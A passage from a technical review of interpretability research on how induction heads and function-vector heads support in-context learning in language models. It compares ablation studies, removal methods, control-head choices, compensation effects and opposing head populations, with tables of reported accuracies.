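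HAPAX prevented most induction heads from forming, but not all. Of the 128 heads in each model, 12 reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in ordinary training, compared with one under HAPAX. The researchers then tested both finished models with five examples per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 34 abstractive tasks, with ordinary prompts and with prompts in which no example had the same answer as the query.

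| Abstractive tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer kept out | HAPAX model, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentences and passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
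| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model did about as well on average as the ordinary model, at 19.5% against 20.6%, and it did better when the answer was kept out of the examples, at 22.1% against 15.1%. On the country-to-capital task with ordinary prompts, it scored 42.3% against 29.6%. It did much worse on extractive tasks, picking the first of five words correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model, and finding a person's name in a sentence 19.9% of the time, compared with 72.0%. These results fit the third view, since models can learn about capitals from training but have to take the words in a list from the prompt.

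The tasks on sentences and passages are the exception. On one of them, judging sentiment, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and the HAPAX model 17.4%. When the right label was missing from the examples, the ordinary model's score fell to 2.7%, so it had evidently relied on the examples for the label. This matches what Yang and colleagues found by ablation. A model can have the ability to judge a review but still need the prompt to supply the label words.

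The comparison that keeps the correct answer out of the prompt somewhat favours HAPAX. If the only labels are Positive and Negative, leaving out the correct one means every example has the other one. A model can then succeed only by departing from the pattern in the prompt, which is easier for a model that copies less. The 22.1% is therefore good evidence that the HAPAX model can produce answers that are not in the prompt, but weaker evidence that it learns better from examples.

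A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored tokens similar to ones that would complete a repeated pair, lowered abstractive accuracy to 10.9% with ordinary prompts. This version excluded more than half of the training tokens, so the model may have done worse because it had less to learn from. All these models are small and did poorly on many tasks, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

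The same paper also reports ablations of its models after training, which bear more directly on the dispute. Removing FV heads lowered abstractive accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, in line with Yin and Steinhardt. The researchers also ablated heads one at a time at the last position of a repeated random sequence. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model, two in the ordinary model and six in the HAPAX model had been making the correct token less likely. A high prefix-matching score is therefore an even poorer guide to copying in a model trained this way.

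### Telling a familiar task from a new one

The best evidence for the third view comes from testing the same model on the same task with two sets of labels, because most other explanations apply equally to both. But Crosbie and Shutova's results include exceptions in both directions. Ablating the strongest induction heads in InternLM2-20B barely reduced its accuracy on SST-2 with the labels Foo and Bar, while ablating those in Llama-3-8B reduced its accuracy on SUBJ a good deal even with ordinary labels.

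The second exception could be explained by saying that Llama-3-8B was unfamiliar with the task, but the view becomes circular if researchers call a task familiar whenever removing induction heads does little harm. Zero-shot accuracy can't establish familiarity either, because a model may know every country's capital and still fail when the prompt contains only the word "Kenya". The gain from adding examples doesn't establish it, since examples help both when they teach a new rule and when they show the model which known rule to apply.

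A fairer check would be to give the intact model an instruction without examples, such as "Name the capital of Kenya" or "Is this sentence subjective or objective?", and count the task as familiar if the model can do it. If Llama-3-8B does poorly on SUBJ without examples, that might explain the loss on SUBJ. The check would not explain the InternLM2 result, because no model could know from training whether Foo stands for positive or negative.

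## Whether the two kinds of head can be separated

To compare induction heads with FV heads, researchers have to remove one kind without the other, which is only partly possible. The strongest heads on each score are mostly different heads, but heads that rank very high on one score usually rank fairly high on the other. How much the exclusion experiment proves depends on what the heads that score high on both do.

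### How far the two sets overlap

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score with the top 2% by FV score. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the twelve models, and 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five.

These percentages represent very few heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set contains 20, so an overlap of 5% is one head and an overlap of 15% is three. Unrelated rankings would share 0.4 heads on average, so one shared head could easily be chance, but three is well above it. The four models with the fewest heads have sets of only one to three heads. Sharing even one head would give them an overlap of at least a third, so they must be among the seven models with no overlap. Because their sets are so small, this is weak evidence of separation.

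The percentiles are more informative. In most models, the top FV heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile on prefix matching, and the top induction heads are at about the same level on FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of about 50 to 100. A typical FV head is therefore not among the top 20 induction heads, but ablating the top 10% or 20% of heads by prefix matching will probably remove it too. This may be why removing many induction heads without excluding FV heads did nearly as much damage as removing FV heads. The shared heads were a minority even in the largest ablations of Pythia 6.9B, but they could still have included most of the 20 strongest FV heads.

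Most heads score close to zero on both measures, so a head can rank at a high percentile with a low score. In Llama-3-8B, only about 3% of heads reach a prefix-matching score of 0.3, so a head at the 93rd percentile would score below that. A typical FV head may therefore do little induction, even if it does more than 90% of heads do.

The correlation could also arise without any shared function. Both kinds of head tend to be in the middle layers, with FV heads slightly deeper, and both respond to the particular prompt more than many heads do. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* ranked heads by how far their output departs from its expected value. Heads already known to take part in in-context learning ranked near the top, and function vectors built from heads chosen this way worked about as well as those built from heads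 with high FV scores. A general sensitivity to context might therefore raise a head's rank on both scores.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* found a similar pattern between FV heads and heads that represent a relation, such as "opposite of", in much the same way whatever the format of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds shared one of their top 20 heads and 28 of their top 100, where about ten would be expected by chance. Induction heads and FV heads are therefore not the only pair whose highest-ranked heads mostly differ while larger sets overlap more than chance predicts.

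### Which heads exclusion removes

A toy model with ten heads shows how exclusion works. All the numbers are invented, and the loss from removing several heads is the sum of their individual losses.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | FV score | Points of accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.002 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.040 | 15 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.015 | 1 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.035 | 20 |
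| E | 0.40 | 0.003 | 1 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1 |
| G | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1 |
| H | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1 |
| I | 0.03 | 0.000 | 1 |
| J | 0.01 | 0.000 | 1 |

Suppose that each ablation removes four heads, and that exclusion spares the top two heads of the other kind:

| Ablation | Heads removed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | A, B, C, D | 37 |
| Induction heads, sparing the top two FV heads (B and D) | A, C, E, F | 4 |
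| FV heads | B, D, F, C | 37 |
| FV heads, sparing the top two induction heads (A and B) | D, F, C, G | 23 |

With exclusion, removing induction heads does almost no harm, while removing FV heads does a lot. Yin and Steinhardt found the same pattern in models with more than a billion parameters. In the toy model, however, the pattern depends entirely on B and D.

Neither ablation with exclusion removes B, because it is in the top two on both scores, so exclusion provides no evidence about heads like B. D has the second-highest FV score and a substantial prefix-matching score of 0.60, but it is not among the top two induction heads. The FV ablation therefore removes D, and the resulting 20-point drop counts as evidence for FV heads. The results would be the same whether D helps by writing a representation of the task into the residual stream or by copying labels from similar examples.

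Exclusion shows that heads scoring high only in prefix matching are dispensable on the tasks tested, but it leaves open whether copying matters in heads that score high on both measures. To find out, researchers would have to disable one function inside a head and leave the other working. The attention knockout that Crosbie and Shutova used is not selective enough for this, because FV heads also attend to the labels in the examples. Removing only the part of a head's output that promotes the token it attends to would come closer to separating the two functions.

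The cut-off affects the two conclusions differently. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, they could still remove FV heads below the top 2%, so the lack of extra harm is stronger evidence that purely inductive heads are dispensable. When they removed FV heads from a model with 1,024 heads, they spared only the 20 strongest induction heads, although FV heads typically rank between 50th and 100th on prefix matching. Many of the FV heads they removed may therefore also have done some induction.

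### How heads change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of seven Pythia models across eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores kept rising until the end of training.

Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before there were strong FV heads, so strong FV heads can hardly explain the early gains. Induction heads may have produced those gains, but the models were also learning many of the words and facts that the tasks require.

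The FV heads that began as prefix matchers once scored as high on prefix matching as dedicated induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. This one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any strong FV heads existed early in training to become induction heads. A falling prefix-matching score is also not specific to future FV heads. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model trained for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, many heads peaked early in prefix matching and then declined.

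Yin and Steinhardt considered two conjectures about these histories:

- **Replacement.** Induction is a stepping stone to the FV mechanism, and a head gives it up once it can do the more effective job.
- **Two jobs in one head.** An FV head combines induction with another mechanism. Its prefix-matching score falls because it now divides its attention among several jobs, although it can still do induction.

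They favoured the replacement explanation. It fits the timing, the slightly deeper position of FV heads and the small effect of removing purely inductive heads, but it does not explain the FV heads that never scored high on prefix matching.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* nearly tested replacement directly. FV heads developed even in its HAPAX model, which had few strong induction heads. When no example contained the right answer, that model also began to solve abstractive tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. This is strong evidence that FV heads can form without an earlier burst of induction heads.

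A weaker form of the replacement conjecture could still be true, because HAPAX did not eliminate prefix matching. The training run was also too short to show whether the two models would have differed later. It used Pythia's settings and ended at step 19,900, soon after the step at which Yin and Steinhardt first saw strong FV heads.

The same study suggests another reason why future FV heads might look like induction heads early in training. The researchers took the output of layer 4 from a partly trained model, which contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into an untrained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded were also among the strongest prefix matchers at the end of training. Some heads thus start with a slight tendency towards prefix matching, which appears once earlier layers supply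 previous-token information. An FV head could have gone through an induction phase because of its initial weights, without needing that phase to learn its later function.

Yin and Steinhardt argue against the two-jobs conjecture on the grounds that removing FV heads without significant prefix-matching scores still greatly reduces accuracy. If FV heads worked by combining induction with something else, heads that don't do induction should matter less. But Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule guaranteed only that the removed heads were outside the top 2% for induction. Like D in the toy model, these heads could still do a useful amount of induction.

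Some heads have two functions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes one in Pythia 410M that attends mainly to the first token of a text, so it would not count as an induction head if researchers sorted heads by their main function. Removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on an induction test, though the intact model scored only 3.7%. Removing all 11 heads with marked inductive behaviour reduced the score to zero. This shows that a head's secondary function can matter, although this head was not an FV head.

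The two conjectures could each be true of different heads in the same model. Some FV heads may have stopped performing induction, others may still perform it, and others may never have performed it. Testing individual heads at several checkpoints, with ablations as well as scores, would show how common each case is.

### Whether one kind feeds the other

Induction heads and FV heads could work in sequence, though this report has so far treated them as competing explanations. FV heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers, so they can use the induction heads' output. If they do, comparing the damage from ablating each kind separately would be misleading.

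Suppose a model scores 60% with all its heads and 20% when it cannot learn from the examples. If FV heads depend on information from induction heads, removing either set or both lowers accuracy to 20%. If each set can compensate for the loss of the other, removing one might leave accuracy at 55%, while removing both lowers it to 20%. Separate ablations would make both sets look essential in the first case and unimportant in the second, and neither result would show what each set contributes.

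Yin and Steinhardt's results fit neither case exactly, because removing FV heads did much more harm than removing induction heads. This counts against a chain in which purely inductive heads supply something FV heads need. The chain could still run through heads with both functions, or FV heads might be able to compensate for missing induction heads but not the reverse. *Causality ≠ Invariance* similarly raises the possibility that the heads it studied are a backup that ordinary ablations don't reveal.

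*Function Induction and Task Generalization* used path patching to trace how models do off-by-one addition. Path patching changes one head's output and lets the change reach only a chosen later head. If the final answer shifts, information must flow from the first head to the second. In Gemma 2 9B, this showed that previous-token heads feed the heads that write "add one", with no ordinary induction head in between. In Llama 2 7B, the heads that carry this rule are in layers 29 to 31, whereas the FV heads that Todd and colleagues found are all before layer 20.

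A circuit for abstract patterns gives a fuller picture of the order in which heads act. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found it in Llama-3-70B, using patterns of arbitrary tokens that follow either the rule ABA or the rule ABB. It has three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, label each token by its role in the pattern, A or B.
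2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the sequence of roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the new pattern and promote it.

Removing the top heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least relevant heads from the same layers did so only when almost all the heads were gone. All three kinds therefore seem indispensable, as one would expect if each depends on the one before it, but ablation could not show what each contributes.

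The function vector experiment in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* separates the last two stages in Gemma 2 2B. The vector raised zero-shot accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. Removing the symbolic induction heads reduced that gain by about a quarter, while removing the retrieval heads, also called readout heads, eliminated most of it.

Copying heads' outputs from ten-example prompts into prompts without examples supports the same order. On ABA, copying only the symbolic induction heads' outputs raised accuracy from 1% to 31%, copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised it to 18%, and copying both raised it to 56%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the symbolic induction heads' outputs worked about equally well when the two prompts had no tokens in common, so they must carry the rule in a form that does not depend on particular tokens, much like a function vector.

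The Gemma result is weaker evidence about FV heads as Yin and Steinhardt define them, because the vector came from 29 heads chosen for their effect on these patterns, not for their FV scores. Before the researchers scaled it up, the vector raised accuracy on ABA only to 2%. The paper reports no ablation of random heads with the vector in place, so part of the loss from removing nine of the model's 208 heads could be general damage. However, removing seven symbolic induction heads did no harm on ABB.

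Under this more abstract definition of induction, the two kinds of head are almost the same. In Llama-3-70B, Yang, Campbell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a head's score for symbolic induction and its FV score, but only 0.13 between symbolic induction and prefix matching. However, they measured the FV scores on the same ABA and ABB patterns, which makes a high correlation more likely. The stages may also vary with training, since *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found only two stages in transformers trained from scratch on such sequences.

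On more ordinary tasks, FV heads also depend on computation in earlier layers. A function vector is approximately a weighted sum of contributions from each example, and in May 2026 Wang and colleagues investigated what determines the weights. They compared the intact model with a version in which information could not pass between examples.

Passing information between examples mattered most when some examples were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, for instance, "put, put" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "go, went" fits only the first. In one such task, three of the ten examples settled which rule applied. These three received 32% of the FV heads' attention to the examples when the examples were isolated, and 61% when information could pass between examples. On unambiguous tasks, passing information between examples mostly reduced a bias towards the latest ones.

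Earlier heads can therefore help FV heads without containing a function vector, by directing their attention to the most informative examples. Wang and colleagues blocked all attention between examples, so their results don't show whether induction heads do this. If induction heads do, their contribution would be easy to miss on tasks such as naming a country's capital, where nearly every example identifies the task.

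Information from other examples could improve a function vector by changing either where FV heads attend or what they find there. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by building the vector in four ways. Let $F(q,v)$ be the accuracy that the vector restores on prompts without examples. Here $q$ is 1 if the attention weights come from the model in which examples exchange information and 0 if they come from the one in which they don't, and $v$ does the same for the content that the heads read. The credit for attention is

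$$\phi_{q} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The credit for attention is the average of two benefits: that of better attention with the old content, and that of better attention with the new content. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, this credit was usually larger than the corresponding credit for content, and more consistently positive.

The same design could separate induction heads from FV heads, with $q$ and $v$ standing for whether each set is intact. Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind at a time, so their ablations don't include the condition with both sets removed. If removing both did much more harm than removing FV heads alone, and more than removing FV heads plus the same number of random heads, then induction heads had been making up for part of the loss of FV heads.

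## How the method of removal and the comparison heads affect the result

To measure a head's importance by ablation, an experimenter must choose what to replace its output with and which other heads to ablate for comparison. Crosbie and Shutova chose differently from Yin and Steinhardt on both points. Each choice can change how important a head appears, and so can the way the rest of the model responds to the ablation.

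### What goes in the head's place

Suppose that a head's output consists of three numbers (a real one has hundreds or thousands). The first reflects something common to all text, the second signals that the prompt is a list of solved examples, and the third indicates the task. The head writes (4, 2, 3) on a country-to-capital prompt, (4, 2, −3) on an antonym prompt and (4, 0, 0) on ordinary prose. An experimenter could ablate it on the country-to-capital prompt in any of these ways:

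| Method | Replacement for (4, 2, 3) | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing |
| Mean ablation over prose | (4, 0, 0) | The part common to all text |
| Mean ablation over both few-shot tasks | (4, 2, 0) | The common part and the format |
| The same head's output on an antonym prompt | (4, 2, −3) | The common part, the format and the wrong task |
| A different head's output | (−1, 5, 2) | Whatever the other head happens to write |

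Random replacement can mean replacing a head's output with the same head's output on another prompt, usually called resample ablation, or with the output of another head, as Yin and Steinhardt did. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference texts.

Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the head's output. In the example, later layers have always received a 4 as the first number, and they may work badly without it even if the head contributes nothing to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because a model pruned this way had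 to keep more of its components to perform well.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the prompt. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which may make later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows what the component contributes. To isolate it, they looked for the constant replacement that does the least harm:

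$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two differ. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so $a^*$ removes as much information as zeros or an average do. If zeros do more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

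Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant raised the loss 11% as much as replacing it with zeros, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as resample ablation. Spoofing therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the damage from zeros and two-thirds of the damage from the mean. However, the median component probably matters little to this task, so deleting its information would do little damage.

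The method of removal may make less difference for very important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that were most important for school maths problems. Performance fell by 41% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36% when means did, a difference well within the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered performance by 6%.

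A head's output also has to be zeroed before the layer's output matrix mixes it with the outputs of the other heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, which removed a mixture of all the heads' outputs. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Crosbie and Shutova describe zeroing the head's own block of the matrix, which avoids the error.

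### The texts behind the average

Both papers relied mainly on mean ablation, but Crosbie and Shutova averaged each head's output over the MNLI prose, while Yin and Steinhardt averaged it over their few-shot prompts. In the three-number example, an ablated head would output something like (4, 0, 0) with Crosbie and Shutova's average and (4, 2, 0) with Yin and Steinhardt's.

This could help explain the disagreement. After Yin and Steinhardt's ablation, an induction head's output might still indicate that the prompt is a list of pairs and that a short answer should come next. If that was the head's main contribution, ablating it this way would seem to do no harm. Averaging over prose would remove that information, so the same head would look important. Yang and colleagues found that models stop answering with the given labels when they lose their induction heads, which makes this explanation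 somewhat more plausible. However, an average over dozens of tasks cannot preserve the labels of any one task.

The prose average might also exaggerate the damage. If a head's output partly reflects the kind of text it is reading, replacing it with the average would give later layers a false signal that a list of letter patterns is prose, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Neither paper ablated the same heads with both kinds of average, so these remain possible explanations. Zero ablation is an indirect test, because zeros preserve neither the format of the examples nor the features of prose.

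### Whether the conclusions survive other methods

Crosbie and Shutova started with zero ablation and report the results in an appendix. The table compares these results with those from mean ablation. It shows accuracy in percent with 10 examples, or 20 for the tasks with four labels.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed, mean | Top 1% removed, zeros | Top 3% removed, mean | Top 3% removed, zeros |
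|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 with Foo/Bar | 94.0 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
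| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, ETHOS with Foo/Bar | 82.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 |

Crosbie and Shutova's conclusion holds with either removal method. On the repetition task, removing about ten of Llama's induction heads gave almost exactly the same accuracy with both. The methods differed most on Llama's word pairs with 3% of heads removed, where accuracy fell 30 points with the prose average and 20 with zeros. This is surprising because zeros are supposed to be the harsher method, and it may mean that the prose average gave the model misleading input. In InternLM2, zeros did slightly more harm than the average on most of the pattern tasks when 3% of heads were removed. Crosbie and Shutova did not report a check with random replacement.

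Yin and Steinhardt's findings held under both zero ablation and random replacement, but they presented these checks only as graphs and did not say whether they had excluded the top heads of the other kind. Their strongest claim comes from ablations with this exclusion. If the checks covered only the simpler ablations, the claim depends on replacement with the few-shot average, which may leave format information behind. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reported similar results in three models with 3 billion parameters, but it used the same mean-ablation procedure, so it does not show whether the claim holds under other methods.

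The choice of reference texts cannot explain the large losses that Crosbie and Shutova found, since those losses also occur when the heads' outputs are replaced with zeros. It could still explain part of the small effect that Yin and Steinhardt found.

### Which random heads to compare with

The studies also drew their random heads from different places:

| Study | Where the random heads came from |
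|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova, mean ablation | The same layers as the induction heads |
| Crosbie and Shutova, zero ablation | Any layer except the last |
| Yin and Steinhardt, extra check | One chosen layer, and other layers once that one ran out |
| *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* | Heads outside the top 300 by induction score |

Matching control heads by layer is usually the stricter test. Induction heads and FV heads both tend to be in the middle layers, so a control from the same layers is more likely to include other useful heads. When Crosbie and Shutova removed 3% of Llama's heads at random, accuracy on the repetition task fell by 11.6 points with layer-matched heads and mean ablation, but by only 0.1 points with heads from almost any layer and zero ablation. The two controls differ in both ablation method and choice of heads, so either could have caused the gap.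 In InternLM2, each control lowered accuracy by 4.0 points.

Huang compared control heads drawn from anywhere in the model with controls drawn from the same layers as the tested heads, using the same method of removal for both. Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on a copying task and selected the five that mattered most. On new examples, removing one of these five lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average. Over 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average loss was 0.029 nats for heads from anywhere and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. Matching by layer nearly doubled the average loss from removing control heads, but that loss was still only about an eighth of the loss from removing the selected heads.

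In Huang's test, the effect of removing random heads varied widely from set to set. For sets drawn from anywhere in the model, the middle 90% of results ranged from a gain of 0.033 nats to a loss of 0.113 nats. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over only three random draws, so their figures for random heads are less certain than those for induction heads, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the largest gaps between the two.

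Yin and Steinhardt's check with one chosen layer shows whether losing that layer is unusually harmful, but its comparison heads are not matched by layer to the induction heads. Pythia 6.9B has 32 heads per layer, so removing 5% of its heads (51) meant removing the whole chosen layer and 19 heads from other layers. At 20%, only 32 of the 205 removed heads came from the chosen layer, which makes the control much like an ordinary random one. Yin and Steinhardt published the graphs without drawing a conclusion from them.

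*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* excluded 300 heads from its control, nearly a third of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. These probably include most of the function vector (FV) heads, since FV heads usually rank high on prefix matching. Ablating the control heads therefore did less damage than ablating truly random heads would have, which makes the induction heads look more important by comparison.

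Even the best random control cannot show that heads matter for a particular task, since some heads are needed for nearly every task. Removing Huang's five heads hurt copying more than removing any of the random sets did, but it also lowered the log probability of the right answer to simple sums by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the effects on the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads, and it shrank in a larger rerun. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage may well affect almost any task.

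Crosbie and Shutova also tested the ablated models without examples, to help separate general damage from a loss of in-context learning. On RTE, removing 1% of Llama's heads, all of them induction heads, lowered accuracy by 6.8 points with ten examples and by 3.9 points with none. More than half of the loss with ten examples may therefore have been general damage. The loss was also greater with examples than without on most of the other tasks, as one would expect if the heads help the model learn from the prompt.

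### When other heads take over

A head that is useful in the intact model can seem unimportant when ablated, because later parts of the model compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of a whole attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output on other prompts. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport a person played. When they ablated layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer.

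Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several families of models. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The ablation would then capture only 40% of the head's direct contribution. Compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, and was sometimes so large that removing a helpful head raised the score.

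Some of this compensation, perhaps 30%, needs no other head to change its behaviour. Before a model computes its token scores, it divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller as well, and everything that remains gets amplified. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the right token's score as

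$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

where $\Delta\text{direct}$ is the change in what the head itself writes towards the token. Take an invented case in which the original score is 10, the head had contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The change is then 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution.

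The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia 160M on the tokens where it helped most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens when they used zeros, on 99% with the mean, and on 91% with resample ablation. Zero ablation may therefore exaggerate a head's importance by disrupting later layers, or hide it by amplifying the remaining signals.

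Heads that suppress an answer can also compensate for removed heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 small after three heads that copy the right name to the end of a sentence were removed. Two later heads normally lower that name's score, because they counteract tokens that earlier parts of the model predict too strongly. After the removal, the earlier parts predicted the name less strongly, so these two heads suppressed it less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation.

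The post *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* gives some informal evidence of compensation on a few-shot task, in which Llama-3-8B had to learn from examples to double a number and add three. Removing every attention head in layers 10 and 11 did not change its answer much, but heads in layer 13 became very active. When layer 13 was also ablated, heads in layer 15 did the same. The post reports no accuracy over a set of prompts, so it shows only that such compensation can happen.

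Redundancy, where several heads already do the same work before the ablation, has a similar effect. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer model to label images from two examples. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, and many of its second-layer heads became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet when the strongest head was the only one left in that layer, the model still scored about 98%. Singh and colleagues warn that relying on ablation alone can lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform a function.

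Redundancy among induction heads is less of a problem for Yin and Steinhardt because they removed up to a fifth of a model's heads at once, which would have included many of the duplicates. Compensation by other kinds of head is harder to rule out, especially when exclusion leaves the strongest FV heads in place. Compensation and redundancy usually make heads look less important than they are, so they weaken a finding that removing induction heads does little harm more than a finding that it does a lot.

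### Heads that work against each other

A group of heads can also seem unimportant because some of its members help while others do harm. In June 2026, Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, reported such a split in Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B. The models saw four pairs of digits with labels and had to label a fifth:

```
3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,
```

The answer here is A, because the rule is that the digits add up to more than 7. In the family of tasks Wang calls hierarchical, the rules compare the digits with a threshold or with each other. In the modular family, they depend on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

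Wang first selected heads whose output depended on the labels in the examples. To find out whether each head supported or opposed the answer required by the rule, Wang used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Wang called the supporting heads writers and the opposing heads cancellers, then removed each group separately, and both together, on 500 new prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

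| Task and model | Intact | Cancellers removed, zeros | Writers removed, zeros | Writers removed, mean | Both removed, zeros | Both removed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 53.6 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 66.6 |
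| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 31.2 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 67.4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 55.6 | 63.0 | 50.4 | 64.4 |

Replacing the cancellers with zeros raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In the smallest model on the hierarchical task, the effects of the two groups cancelled out almost exactly. Removing the writers lowered the model's preference for the right label over the wrong one by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. An experimenter who only removed both groups together could have concluded that none of these 14 heads mattered.

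The choice between zeros and means could reverse the direction of the effect on accuracy. Pythia 1B scored 54.6% on the modular task when intact. Its score fell to 31.2% when zeros replaced its writers' outputs and rose to 63.4% when means did. Yet both methods lowered its average preference for the right label.

The accuracy figures need some caution because the intact models did poorly on these tasks. If the prompts sampled the digits and rules evenly, a model that always gave the more common label would score about 61% on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. Every intact model scored below these levels. Some of the gains may therefore come from a shift towards the common label rather than better use of the examples, which would also explain why accuracy could rise while the preference for the right label fell.

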